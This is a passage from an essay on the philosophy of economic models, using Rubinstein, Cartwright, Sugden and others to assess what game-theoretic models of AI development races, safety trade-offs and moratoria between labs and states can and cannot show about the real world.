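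The two remarks can be reconciled if the theorist provides the story and someone who knows the situation provides the advice. Rubinstein worked on bargaining theory for years, but he declined when people asked him to help them negotiate the purchase of an apartment. He said that his professional knowledge was of no use in the matter, though he didn't deny having common sense or experience of life. If he is right, the model contributes little to any sound advice, and a sensible person who knew the situation might have given the same advice without it.

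Rubinstein concludes that a good model can have enormous influence through culture, meaning the accepted ideas and conventions that affect how people think and behave. He is uneasy about this influence, partly because economics students in a survey he conducted proposed more layoffs than other students did.

### Models that are neither right nor wrong

Rubinstein (2026), in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, extends the comparison with a short story by Chekhov. A man settles accounts with his children's governess and invents deductions that reduce the eighty rubles he owes her to eleven. When she thanks him, he is furious that she didn't protest. He gives her the full eighty and reflects on how easy it is to be strong in this world.

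Rubinstein turns the story into a game. The employer can propose up to 17 cuts of one ruble each, and the governess can accept each cut or quit, which costs her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles. In equilibrium she accepts eight cuts and he stops there, because she would refuse the next one. With nine possible cuts left, she would expect to lose all nine rubles if she accepted it, which is more than quitting costs her. If there were 18 possible cuts, she would lose nothing. The theorem is correct, but it has almost nothing to do with what moves a reader of Chekhov. In Rubinstein's new ending, the governess refuses the first cut and leaves with a suitcase she had already packed.

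He concludes that models, like stories, are neither right nor wrong. He thinks people should ask whether a model is meaningful, interesting, original or beautiful. In his view, it doesn't need predictive power, and nobody has to test it.

Rubinstein's list of virtues also includes "realistic," however, and judging whether a model is realistic requires comparing it with the world. In *Comments on Economic Models, Economics, and Economists*, Rubinstein (2017) says that tests of a model should focus on its assumptions rather than its predictions, and he draws an analogy with stories. A romance between a Jewish student and a Palestinian student in Jerusalem could interest him even if no such couple ever existed. One that began with an Israeli man and an Arab woman doing their army service together would not, because nobody could believe the opening.

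### Who supplies the moral

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had also compared models to fables but came to think the comparison hides a problem. In *Models*, Cartwright (2010) points out that a fable generally comes with its lesson attached, whereas most well-known parables need an interpretation from outside. She thinks models tend to be more like parables.

In one of the parables she cites, a householder hires labourers at dawn for a penny a day. He hires more as the day goes on, some with only an hour of work left, and pays them all a penny. The men who have worked since morning complain. From the same events, an employer might draw the lesson that people may do as they like with their own money, and a preacher might draw the lesson that God is as generous to late converts as to early ones.

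Cartwright regards what happens in a model as a concrete instance of a lesson that applies more widely when stated more abstractly. It is hard to know which "ladder of abstraction" to climb, and how far. A team in the Oxford model is also a contestant, and a contestant is also a rational agent, so a result about teams could be an instance of a lesson about any of these. Real experiments raise the same problem. If students take more risks after seeing their rivals' scores, the experimenter still has to decide whether the lesson is about students, competitors or people in general.

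Robustness checks are little help in identifying a model's lesson. Cartwright allows that adding more realistic causes to a model may help show whether any result carries over to other situations, but she denies that it shows which result to carry over.

Authors who attach a moral to their own model are interpreting it, as any other reader would. In their abstract on the Oxford model, Armstrong and colleagues state that information increases the risks, but they could have written a different abstract from the same formulas. In the body of the report they encourage sharing in some races, and they could have made that the headline.

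### Three lessons from one race

Here are three lessons that someone might draw from the Oxford model, each more abstract than the one before:

1. Rival laboratories that can see each other skimp on safety.
2. Information harms contestants who can buy position with shared risk.
3. Knowledge can hurt a group of rational agents.

A laboratory director could act on the lesson about laboratories by keeping progress secret. But defending the lesson requires a good deal of evidence, both that caution slows real laboratories and that their enmity and the importance of skill fall in the range where learning about rivals raises the risk. The lesson also leaves unclear what laboratories are supposed to see about one another. The teams in the Oxford model see each other's ability, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's conduct, which helps them keep a pact.

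The lesson about contestants covers far more than AI. It could apply to states developing a dangerous weapon, or to banks that gain market share by taking risks that threaten the whole financial system. Someone can defend it without knowing anything about AI laboratories, because the description of the contestants now includes the model's main features. Anyone who applies it to AI laboratories must first show that the laboratories fit this description, so much of the difficulty now lies in applying the lesson rather than defending it.

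Even this lesson is too strong. In the Oxford model, teams with moderate enmity and a low μ can get ahead by increasing a risk they all share, yet learning each other's capability makes them safer. The lesson needs either a "sometimes" or a stated range in which it holds.

A single example is enough to prove that knowledge *can* hurt a group of rational agents, and the Oxford model provides one. At full enmity and μ = 1.5, two teams are each worse off when both know their own strength than when neither does. No discovery about AI laboratories could overturn this. But the lesson is also true for reasons that have nothing to do with races. Neighbours who would all gain by insuring one another against fire lose the chance once they know whose house will burn. A laboratory director who accepts the lesson still doesn't know whether to publish.

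As the lessons on the list become more abstract, they become easier to defend and less useful. This is because they claim less about laboratories, and because "harms" becomes "can hurt" in the most abstract one. Abstraction alone doesn't make a claim safer, since a broader claim is normally riskier. For example, "Knowledge hurts groups of rational agents" is very abstract and plainly false.

The equations are about the numbers c, s, e and μ, and they are the same whichever lesson a reader prefers. They also allow quite different routes from the model to a lesson. For example, when each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take less care, and a reader could draw the lesson that the competitors least likely to win are the most dangerous if they do.

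Rubinstein has shown that the moral of a theorem can come from outside it. He and Michele Piccione took the standard model of an exchange economy and replaced ownership with strength, so that a stronger person can take what a weaker one has. Under some technical conditions, the equilibrium of this "jungle" is efficient, just as a market equilibrium is. Rubinstein wanted the model to make economics students doubt what they had learned about competitive markets. A student who had concluded from the market theorem that markets are good would have to say the same of the jungle, or admit that their approval of markets came from something other than the theorem.

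Evidence about the world could help decide how general the lesson should be. Cartwright thinks that carrying a result over often relies on assuming that a factor has a "capacity", a stable power to push things in a certain direction, and that justifying this assumption takes a great deal of highly varied, independent evidence. If researchers found that people in sport, business and arms races all cut corners when they learn that a rival is close behind, the lesson about contestants would be at about the right level. If they found this only among contestants who hated each other, the lesson should mention the hatred.

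### Morals and predictions

In political science, Johnson (2020) argues in *Models-As-Fables* that researchers use formal models as people use fables, for conceptual purposes. He rejects what he calls the standard rationale for these models, that researchers derive predictions from them and test those predictions against evidence, because it doesn't describe what political scientists do. Johnson (2014) makes a similar case about political philosophy in *Models Among the Political Theorists*, arguing that John Rawls and Michel Foucault each relied on a model without meaning to test predictions from it.

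Johnson's main example is a decades-long debate. Theorists argued first that majority rule is generally unstable, then that institutional rules can produce stable outcomes, and later they treated the institutions themselves as equilibria. In *Models, Conceptual and Predictive*, his critics Dowding and Lenine (2021) summarise the moral as the claim that small changes in institutions can have vast effects on outcomes. A political scientist who has learned this will look at rules that others might ignore, and Johnson understandably thinks this is valuable even without a prediction.

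Johnson says he follows Cartwright, and he cites the 2010 paper in which she concluded that models are more like parables than fables. This matters for his defence, because if the moral has to come from outside the model, someone has to justify that moral.

Dowding and Lenine reply that Johnson's morals are predictions. They distinguish a forecast from a scientific prediction, which has the form "if X, then expect Y" and can give very little detail. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Johnson could draw the moral that people won't always cooperate, even in their common interest. Dowding and Lenine would say that in situations like the prisoner's dilemma we can expect a result that is worse for everyone. They admit that this part of the disagreement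 may be merely verbal.

They insist, though, that models can be true or false at the right level of detail. If truth didn't matter, they argue, we couldn't distinguish an explanation of storms that cites condensing air from one that cites Norse gods. They seem to be right about any moral that people intend to use. Someone who tells a laboratory to keep its results secret because of the Oxford model is relying on a claim about laboratories, whether or not they call it a moral.

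The conditional form does make it possible to explain away failed predictions, as Dowding and Lenine themselves note. When experimenters found that people cooperate more than predicted for the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists replied that the subjects had different preferences from the players in the game, or had misunderstood the rules. They may have been right, but if the only evidence that a situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma is that people cooperated in it, no result can count against the prediction.

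### Whether a fable can be wrong

Ingrao (2018), in *Models in Economics*, thinks that economists have made this kind of escape far too easy. She quotes Gilboa and colleagues, who treat a model as a theoretical case that isn't meant to be general and so cannot be wrong if the mathematics is correct. She respects the honesty of Rubinstein's refusal to trust game theory to solve policy problems, which she calls his "honest disclaimer", but asks what models are for if they add so little to anyone's understanding of policy. She also finds that many economists don't keep to the disclaimer. In his Nobel lecture of 2004, about three years before the global financial crisis began, Edward Prescott suggested that a paper he had co-written might have helped to make the economy more stable.

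Ingrao also doubts that real fables have one lesson each. If the grasshopper starves in winter, the moral may be that one should save, that a neighbour will die if we show no compassion, or that songs give plenty of joy. On this view Cartwright's contrast is a little overstated, since readers can find another moral even in a fable that states its own. Ingrao concludes that economists need history, philosophy and careful prose to connect models to the world, and that they have neglected the standards of that work because they regard only the mathematics as rigorous.

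A story by itself may be neither right nor wrong, as Rubinstein says, but its teller can make several kinds of mistake. One is to draw a moral that doesn't fit the story. For example, "the more the teams know about each other, the greater the danger" is false of many races within the Oxford model, and readers can check this from the formulas without knowing anything about AI.

The opening may also be false of the people the story is supposed to be about, which is the kind of failure Rubinstein would look for. If careful laboratories developed AI just as fast as careless ones, perhaps because careful work produces fewer failures to repair, laboratories would have no reason to give up safety for a better position in the race. The theorem would still hold, and the lesson might still be true of other contestants, but it would be a mistake to tell laboratories that the story was about them.

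Even if the opening is right, real people may not behave as the story requires. Rubinstein's address contains an example, though he used it to show that researchers can find regularities without a model. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named more then pays $5 to the one who named less. If both say $300, either could get $304 by saying $299 instead. The same reasoning applies to every amount above $180, so the only equilibrium is for both to say $180. The logic is much like that of teams who each cut safety slightly to get ahead of the other.

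Rubinstein put this game to people who planned to attend his lectures at nine universities in six countries. About 56% chose $300 and only 13% chose $180. They were only imagining the game, and undercutting could gain them just a few dollars, so their answers are weak evidence of how companies would behave with far more at stake. They do show that an equilibrium can be a poor predictor of what people do, even in a simple game.

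The moral may be false of the situations it is meant to describe. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which contests count, including how hostile the contestants must be and how much skill must matter, and then compare contestants who knew their rivals' strength with others who didn't. If the informed contestants regularly took more care in contests where the Oxford formulas imply less care, the lesson about contestants would be wrong for that range of contests. No such study would refute the lesson that knowledge can hurt a group of rational agents.

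## Credible worlds and the step from an imagined race to a real one

Rubinstein is content for a model to be a good story, but Robert Sugden, another economic theorist, believes that models of places that never existed can also teach us something true about the real world. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) complains about colleagues who admit in private that they are only playing a game, and asks why he should have to listen to them. To explain how models can teach us about the real world, he looks at two that he admires.

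### Used cars and a checkerboard

George Akerlof's "market for lemons" is a model of trade in used cars, some of which are bad ("lemons"). Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Any car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both would gain from a sale.

Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. At a price of $6,000, owners offer only the cars they value at $6,000 or less. These are worth $3,000 on average to the owners and $4,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $6,000. At any lower price, owners withdraw the best remaining cars, and the average car still on offer is again worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold. If the owners knew no more about each car's quality than the buyers did, the average car would be worth $5,000 to an owner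 and $7,500 to a buyer, and they could trade at a price in between.

Akerlof wanted to explain why nearly new cars cost so much less than new ones. His result is too strong, since people do sell used cars. He also gave no evidence that sellers know more than buyers. He then pointed to insurance, credit in poor countries and other markets that seemed to him to resemble the model in some way. Where a market differed from the model, he suggested that guarantees or brand names had developed to solve the problem. Sugden observes that a follower of Karl Popper, who thought scientific theories must be open to refutation, would call this pseudo-science.

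Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation needs only a sheet of paper ruled into 64 squares and some dimes and pennies. The coins stand for two groups of people, and some squares stay empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Each move may leave other coins with too few neighbours of their own kind, and the moves continue until every coin meets the condition. The coins tend to end up in sharply separate blocks, although each would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood. Sugden ran the model on a computer with various settings and kept getting this result.

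Akerlof and Schelling both want readers to believe that some cause F operates in the world, that some effect R occurs, and that F produces R. For Akerlof, F is sellers knowing more than buyers, and R is bad goods driving out good ones. For Schelling, F is a mild dislike of being heavily outnumbered, and R is sharp segregation. They support the first two claims with informal examples and the third with their models.

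Some economists read both models as exercises in logic, which show at most that segregation doesn't have to come from strong prejudice. Sugden objects that, if that were so, neither author would have needed to discuss so many real markets and social settings. In a later paper, Sugden regrets having called their approach clearly realist and accepts that many modellers see their work as exploring concepts, but he still defends his account.

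### The leap from F and R in the model to F and R in the world

A modeller can prove that a factor F causes a result R only within the model. If Schelling had claimed only that people would segregate if they lived on a checkerboard, came in two colours and met all his other assumptions, he would have been stating a theorem. But he wants to say something about cities in general, where those assumptions don't hold. Sugden identifies three patterns of reasoning that someone might use to move from the theorem to a claim about the world.

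| Claim | Explanation | Prediction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model world, F causes R | Premise | Premise | Premise |
| F operates in the real world | Premise | Premise | Conclusion |
| R occurs in the real world | Premise | Conclusion | Premise |
| In the real world, F causes R | Conclusion | | |

In each pattern, the premises give only some reason to believe the conclusion. Someone who accepts the conclusion makes an inductive leap from F causing R in one case to F causing R more generally.

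For an AI race, F might be rivalry between developers who fall behind by taking care, and R a disaster caused by the winner's carelessness. Explanation and abduction both require R as a premise, and this disaster hasn't happened, so only prediction is left. Schelling's readers, however, can compare his model's effects with real ones. Real cities are segregated, and the boundaries between their neighbourhoods shift over time while the segregation lasts, as they do on the board.

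The Oxford model could help to explain a smaller effect if one were observed, such as developers cutting back their testing whenever a rival drew close. That observation would support only the beginning of the model's story.

### What makes a world credible

Sugden thinks people can draw conclusions about the real world from a model more confidently when they can see the model as a description of how the world could be. He compares models to realistic novels. Readers don't ask whether the events happened, but they object if someone acts out of character or a historical novel contains an anachronism.

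One requirement is coherence, which means that the assumptions should fit together as well as not contradict each other. Sugden would object to a model in which people are extremely rational in one situation but follow crude rules of thumb in another, with no reason for the difference, because the modeller may have chosen the mixture to get a particular answer.

The assumptions must also fit what people know about causes in the real world. Schelling prepares his readers for the checkerboard by describing a cafeteria at a baseball training camp. Players sit down casually at a mixed table, but a player feels self-conscious about joining six players of the other colour. Anyone who recognises the feeling will find the coins' behaviour easier to believe.

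A model's details don't have to match any real case. A novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman may call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, since he must have some name, age and home, but an absurd name would spoil the book. Akerlof's assumption that cars are worth exactly 50% more to buyers than to sellers is similarly arbitrary but fairly representative of people who trade cars.

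### Isolation and stable causes

Others think a model isolates one cause from the rest, as a laboratory experiment does. Sugden doubts this because the checkerboard isn't a real city with things taken away. He asks what one would have to seal off to turn Norwich into a checkerboard.

Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, replies that isolation is a property of the finished model, regardless of how its author built it. Schelling's city has no zoning, no large differences in income and no groups acting together, so only individual choices can produce the segregation. A model can also isolate causes through an apparent addition, as when economists assume that people have perfect information. This seems to give people superhuman minds, but it removes the search for information from the model. Mäki therefore sees no real conflict between isolated causes and credible worlds.

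Mäki calls such assumptions "strategic falsehoods" in *Realistic realism about unrealistic models*. His favourite example is J. H. von Thünen's model of farming around a single town, on a plain with no rivers or hills and equally fertile soil everywhere. In the model, different kinds of farming form rings around the town. Such rings don't appear on real maps, but von Thünen isolated the effect of distance on land use, and distance can affect land use in the same way where there are rivers and hills.

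This last step troubles Cartwright. A physicist who has isolated the pull of gravity can use the result elsewhere, because gravity makes the same contribution when other forces are present and physicists know how to add the forces together. In her view, inferences from a credible world are likewise justified only if the cause has a stable capacity, which she also requires for applying a model's lesson elsewhere.

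She also has a doubt specific to economic models. Economics has few general principles, so modellers have to add a lot of structure to derive anything interesting, and the result may depend on that structure. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, report her worry that such assumptions "overconstrain" what a model can yield. Induction from a model to the real situation is unreliable when the two are known to differ in ways that affect the result.

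Cartwright and Sugden disagree about whether Schelling's model has this fault. Cartwright points out that if people always prefer more integration to less, the resulting pattern depends on the shape of the space they live in. Sugden replies that she is assuming wholly different preferences, so her example casts no doubt on what Schelling said about people who dislike being outnumbered. He seems to be right about that case, but his reply doesn't answer her general point.

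The Oxford model has the kind of structure that worries Cartwright. The assumption that teams pursue what they value implies nothing about safety without the rules of the race, one of which is that the team with the highest score is certain to win. This rule makes the runner-up's threat to overtake so powerful when capabilities are public. If the highest score only gave a team a better chance of winning, a small cut in safety would improve its odds only slightly. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this rule in their more general model, which is one reason to trust their results more than the original ones.

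### Credible stories about impossible things

Several philosophers have used Sugden's idea more modestly, as a reason to believe that what happens in a model *could* happen. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, doubts that it justifies even this belief.

If a model only has to be coherent to be credible, a credible model may describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics foresee them committing. The story is coherent and easy to follow, though seeing the future may well be impossible. The plot of an early science fiction novel depended on a disturbance in the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. A reader who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the idea would have had no reason to find the plot incredible.

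A natural reply is that a judgement of credibility counts only if it draws on the right background knowledge. Sjölin Wirling accepts this as a strategy but thinks its defenders still have to say which sense of "possible" they mean, what knowledge is required and how people get it. That knowledge can't be a full theory of the subject, since scientists use toy models where they have no such theory. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling proposes treating a model as a counterpart of a real system that resembles it in the relevant ways, though this requires someone to know which ways are relevant.

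Her challenge is a problem for AI race models. People know enough about rivalry to judge whether the teams behave believably, but they know much less about transformative AI. A story in which one team's system determines the outcome for everyone as soon as it is finished may be like the ether novel, credible to readers who don't yet know how the technology works.

Kuorikoski and Lehtinen think of modelling as argument with the help of tools such as equations, diagrams and computers, and would rather not begin with imagined worlds. Most people need pen and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers, and the answer may surprise them even though the numbers they started with implied it. Similarly, a model can surprise its author but can't contain more information about the world than its assumptions do.

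They also think that Sugden's judgements of similarity depend on robustness, though he doesn't say so. People in real cities live in clusters and on top of one another, so a checkerboard taken literally is "surely an incredible world". Readers accept it because they believe that the shape of the board makes no difference to the result. Schelling claimed this without proving it, and later research has partly supported him. To judge whether a model is similar enough to the world, we therefore also have to know which differences would change its result.

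### Would an insider believe in the race?

Suppose someone who knows the AI laboratories well reads the Oxford model as Sugden would read a novel. That reader would have to judge whether four of the model's assumptions are believable and, for any that aren't, whether the story needs them.

The insider would probably reject the assumption that each company chooses its level of safety only once, since companies keep revising their precautions. The assumption is easier to believe of a short final stretch, when each company has committed to a plan and can't revise it in time. But it matters more than a detail like Frank's age, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain a slower pace by responding to each other.

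The assumption that all teams feel the same enmity is just as false, but the story still holds without it. When two teams' capabilities are public, the runner-up's enmity limits how careful the leader can be, and the leader's own enmity has no effect. With a lead of 0.2, raising the runner-up's enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. Letting enmity differ between teams makes the model more believable and also shows that a leader can take more care if the runner-up fears it less.

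Insiders would disagree about the assumption that the race has a single winner. Rival companies have often matched each other's AI models within months, and being first has not ended the competition. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development may still believe that the first company across some threshold will stay ahead for good. But the Oxford model also requires that the losers' carelessness does no harm, which is believable only if the winner can stop them from finishing their own systems.

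The trade-off between safety and speed is the most important of the four, since the whole race depends on it. An insider would probably accept that evaluations take time and that people who work on safety could be working on capabilities. It is less clear that they would accept the exact size of the trade-off, and the results are sensitive to it. If complete safety lowered a team's score by half as much as the model assumes, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the risk would fall from 82% to 64% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 73% to 49% when both capabilities are public.

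Sugden's test of coherence raises a different problem. The teams are clever enough to work out an equilibrium, and in the worst case they can see that they are heading for an outcome they all rank last. Yet none of them tries to talk to the others. A novelist would have to explain this, perhaps by hostility between the characters or by laws against collusion.

Mäki distinguishes several things that "credible" might mean. A mechanism is conceivable if people can see it as possible given their general beliefs about minds and societies. It is plausible if they have specific evidence that it is probably at work in a particular real case. A model may also be persuasive, which depends partly on its author's rhetorical skill and on what the audience already believes. The Oxford race is conceivable, and it has persuaded many readers to take racing seriously. Whether it is plausible depends largely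 on how much taking care slows a laboratory down, which had to be assumed in the model.

### A class with no finished members

Even if an imagined race is thoroughly believable, the inductive step from it to a real race still needs to be justified. Sugden defends the step from an imaginary city to a real one by comparing it with induction between real cities. Someone who has observed segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and five other American cities will expect to find it in Cleveland, because the forces in the Cleveland housing market are probably much the same. The seven cities serve as natural models of Cleveland. Sugden then asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's. If people can reason from one real city to another, he sees no reason why they shouldn't reason from an imaginary one.

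The comparison works because the class that includes the checkerboard also includes many real cities. Sugden adds in a note that the variety of those cities helps too. If such different cities are all segregated, the cause is unlikely to be something that differs between them.

No race to the first transformative AI has finished, so the class of such races contains several invented ones and one real one still in progress. Inventing more races doesn't help us draw conclusions about the real one, just as inventing more checkerboards wouldn't have helped Schelling if nobody had ever seen a city.

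One remedy is to define the class more broadly, so that it includes patent races. These are plentiful, many have finished, and a patent gives the prize to one winner, so they could show whether firms hurry when they think a rival is close. But a firm that loses a patent race usually benefits if the winner's product fails, because that reopens the market. In the Oxford model, a rival's failure destroys every team, which can give a team a reason to let a careful rival win.

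Arms races involve hostility, secrecy and the risk of a disaster that both sides would suffer, but they seldom have a finishing line. Both sides may end up with the weapon, and the danger then depends on how they behave for decades afterwards rather than on how carefully the first of them built it. If the disaster is one that nobody survives, the historical record is also a biased sample, because historians can study only the races that avoided it, however dangerous those races were.

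Someone might therefore take the effect of closeness from patent races and the effect of a shared disaster from arms races, and combine them. This assumes that each cause would have the same effect in combination as it had separately. John Stuart Mill thought that social causes always combine in this way, like forces in physics, but Sugden rejects Mill's argument and finds the assumption implausible as a general rule. He didn't need it for Cleveland, because whatever forces produce segregation were already operating together in Baltimore, but an inference about an AI race that combines effects from different kinds of race does need it. Cartwright's objection is strongest here, because such an inference requires stable capacities.

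The contests to release each new generation of AI models may offer a better class of cases. Many of them have finished, the contestants include the companies that people worry about, and insiders know how much testing each company did and why it stopped. If companies regularly tested less when they learned that a rival was about to launch, that would be good evidence for the part of the Oxford model about how developers respond to competition. It would be weaker evidence about a final race. A company that rushes out a product to beat a rival by a week might behave differently if it believed its survival was at stake, and nobody could learn from the earlier releases whether it would become more careful or less.

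## How-possibly explanations of disaster and of restraint

A model of an AI race may show how a disaster could come about, even if nobody can infer from it what a real race will be like. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation. It describes a way something could happen without claiming that it did or will happen that way, whereas a how-actually explanation describes how something did happen. A detective who finds an unlocked window can explain how a burglar could have entered the house, but needs evidence such as footprints or a confession to explain how the burglar did enter.

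Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, traces how-possibly explanations to William Dray's 1957 book *Laws and Explanations in History*. For Dray, when people think an event could not have happened, a how-possibly explanation removes that impression by identifying a condition the event needed, whereas a how-actually explanation gives conditions that were enough to produce the event. Richard Reiner later pointed out that the event need not have depended on the condition a how-possibly explanation identifies. For example, a burglar who came in through a window could have used a door instead, but the window was an essential part of one way in.

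Çevik (2025), citing Grüne-Yanoff, Ylikoski and Aydinonat among others, reports that philosophers who think economic models explain things mostly take them to explain how-possibly.

### Possible in what sense

In *How-possibly explanations in economics*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021) distinguish objective from epistemic how-possibly explanations. Something is objectively possible if the world allows it, and epistemically possible if our knowledge does not rule it out. If a landslide has closed a mountain pass and walkers haven't heard about it, crossing the pass today is epistemically possible for them but objectively impossible.

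Objective possibility also comes in different strengths. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction, but the laws of physics rule it out. A company that gives away all its products forever would break no law of physics, but it is economically impossible because it would run out of money.

A theorem about an AI race shows only that an outcome is logically possible. The Oxford formulas prove that every team in a race could, without contradiction, rank disaster last and still take almost no precautions. Whether such a race is economically possible for real companies depends on facts about them, such as how much caution slows them down.

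Epistemic possibility is much easier to show, because people know so little about these races. It is hard to rule out any of the races in the Oxford model, but just as hard to rule out one in which rivals become more careful as they get closer. The less people know, the more things are possible in this sense, and the less informative it is to learn that any one of them is possible. Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien raise this worry in their subtitle by asking whether "anything goes".

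### Learning by giving up a belief

Grüne-Yanoff separates useful possibilities from idle ones by asking whether someone learns from the model. He thinks they do when it justifies a change in their confidence in a hypothesis about the world, such as that something is impossible or that one thing always requires another. He argues that such a belief can be undermined even by what philosophers call a minimal model, which has no established resemblance to anything real.

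Grüne-Yanoff's first example is Schelling's checkerboard. He says people widely believed that segregation required racist preferences. The coins on the board segregate without such preferences, which gave those people a reason to be less confident. A city government might also change its policy, since reducing racism might not be enough to end segregation.

A family of related models can show what an outcome depends on, whereas a single model shows only one way it could happen. Grüne-Yanoff describes an attempt to reproduce the population history of a Native American settlement from data on soil and weather. The modellers tried many rules for when households would have children, split up or leave, given their harvests. None reproduced the final exodus of the whole population. This gave them reason to think that poor harvests alone could not explain the exodus, and that a model would have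 to include social or cultural attractions elsewhere.

Grüne-Yanoff accepts that we learn nothing from a model that shows something is possible if everybody already believed it was. He describes "the delicate art of the modeler" as sensing what a scientific community is convinced of and building a model that changes its mind.

Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, replies that defenders of this view have not explained which features of a minimal model we are supposed to learn from. He argues that no one can learn about a real target from such a model without adding information or assumptions about that target. The checkerboard shows why this objection is serious. Suppose someone believes that only racism can segregate real cities, with their actual housing markets and laws. Coins on a board do not contradict this belief. To argue against it, one has to add that residents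 have the preference assigned to the coins and that nothing about real cities would prevent that preference from having the same effect.

Grüne-Yanoff had already conceded part of this. He wrote that people learn from a model only in combination with their background knowledge, and that beings with unlimited mental powers would not need models. People can use a model to work out what their own beliefs imply, as they can use multiplication in Kuorikoski and Lehtinen's example. This is a reply to an objection Fumagalli might make, that people are then learning from their background knowledge rather than from the model.

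The rest of the disagreement depends on whether the impossibility claim is about logic or about the real world. If someone claims it is logically impossible for mild preferences to add up to sharp segregation, one checkerboard refutes the claim without any facts about cities. If the claim is about real cities, Fumagalli is right that the model isn't enough without evidence about them. People often use the same words for both kinds of claim, as when they say that rational states would never agree to stop racing.

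### When both states prefer a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built their model to oppose the claim that a moratorium on superintelligence is always against a state's self-interest. One state, the frontrunner, leads the other, the laggard, by Δ in capability. Each state chooses once whether to pause, which makes its system completely safe, or to race, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

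A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses to a safe rival. W is the winner's advantage, which plays much the same role as enmity in the Oxford model. If there is a catastrophe, both states get −C. A disaster is worth 0 in the Oxford model, which corresponds to C = 0. Roussel and colleagues allow C to exceed 1, so a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it gains from a safe win.

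If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, but the formula always produces a winner, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the states are level and σ is 0.1, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

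Suppose the rival has paused. A state that races gains W times the increase in its chance of winning, but if it wins and its system fails, it loses the 1 it would have had from a safe win and suffers C as well. Let P be its chance of winning if it pauses too, and P′ its chance if it races. It does at least as well by pausing when

0.15 × P′ × (1 + C) ≥ W × (P′ − P).

If the states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.32 and the left-hand side is about 0.12 × (1 + C). Each state will therefore keep to a moratorium if C is above about 1.6.

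Pausing is less attractive if the rival is racing. A level state that pauses cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, while the total risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. Pausing is then worth it only if C exceeds about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, each state will do whatever it expects the other to do, so there are two equilibria. Roussel and colleagues call this range Trust.

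In the range they call Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both states to race, and in Safe Harmony it is for both to pause. In a fourth range, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The figures below come from their formulas, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
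| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | C above 3.6 |

A larger lead makes a moratorium harder to sustain, because the laggard has little chance of winning unless it races. But with these settings, if C is above about 4.2, a moratorium is an equilibrium however large the lead is. Reducing the winner's advantage also makes a moratorium easier to sustain. When the states are level, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

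The model's pause is a rather generous version of a moratorium, because even if both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, the public call for a prohibition that Roussel and colleagues discuss, would keep the ban in place until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for it. That might take a very long time or never happen.

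If neither state built anything during a ban, a state that broke it would presumably be certain to win. Suppose each state values the present situation at half of a safe win. Each would then keep to the ban only if C exceeded about 2.3, instead of 1.6. A moratorium is still possible under this assumption, but only if states fear a catastrophe more.

### When no catastrophe is large enough to deter

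Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the belief that states will hold back if the potential disaster is bad enough. In the model, two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all the cognitive work that people do. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system works and is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. If it fails, both states lose D.

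The leader expects (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If S is below a half, leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

The leader expects a gain, however, only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a state would rather lead than follow even though it expects to lose by deploying.

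Suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and let I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100. The two thresholds are then 20 and 120. If V is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50. If D doubles to 200, they expect to lose 80 and 100. Leading is still better by 20, and the suicide region now extends to 220.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The threshold for a first strike then includes the loss from failure, so with the same numbers, doubling D raises it from 120 to 220.

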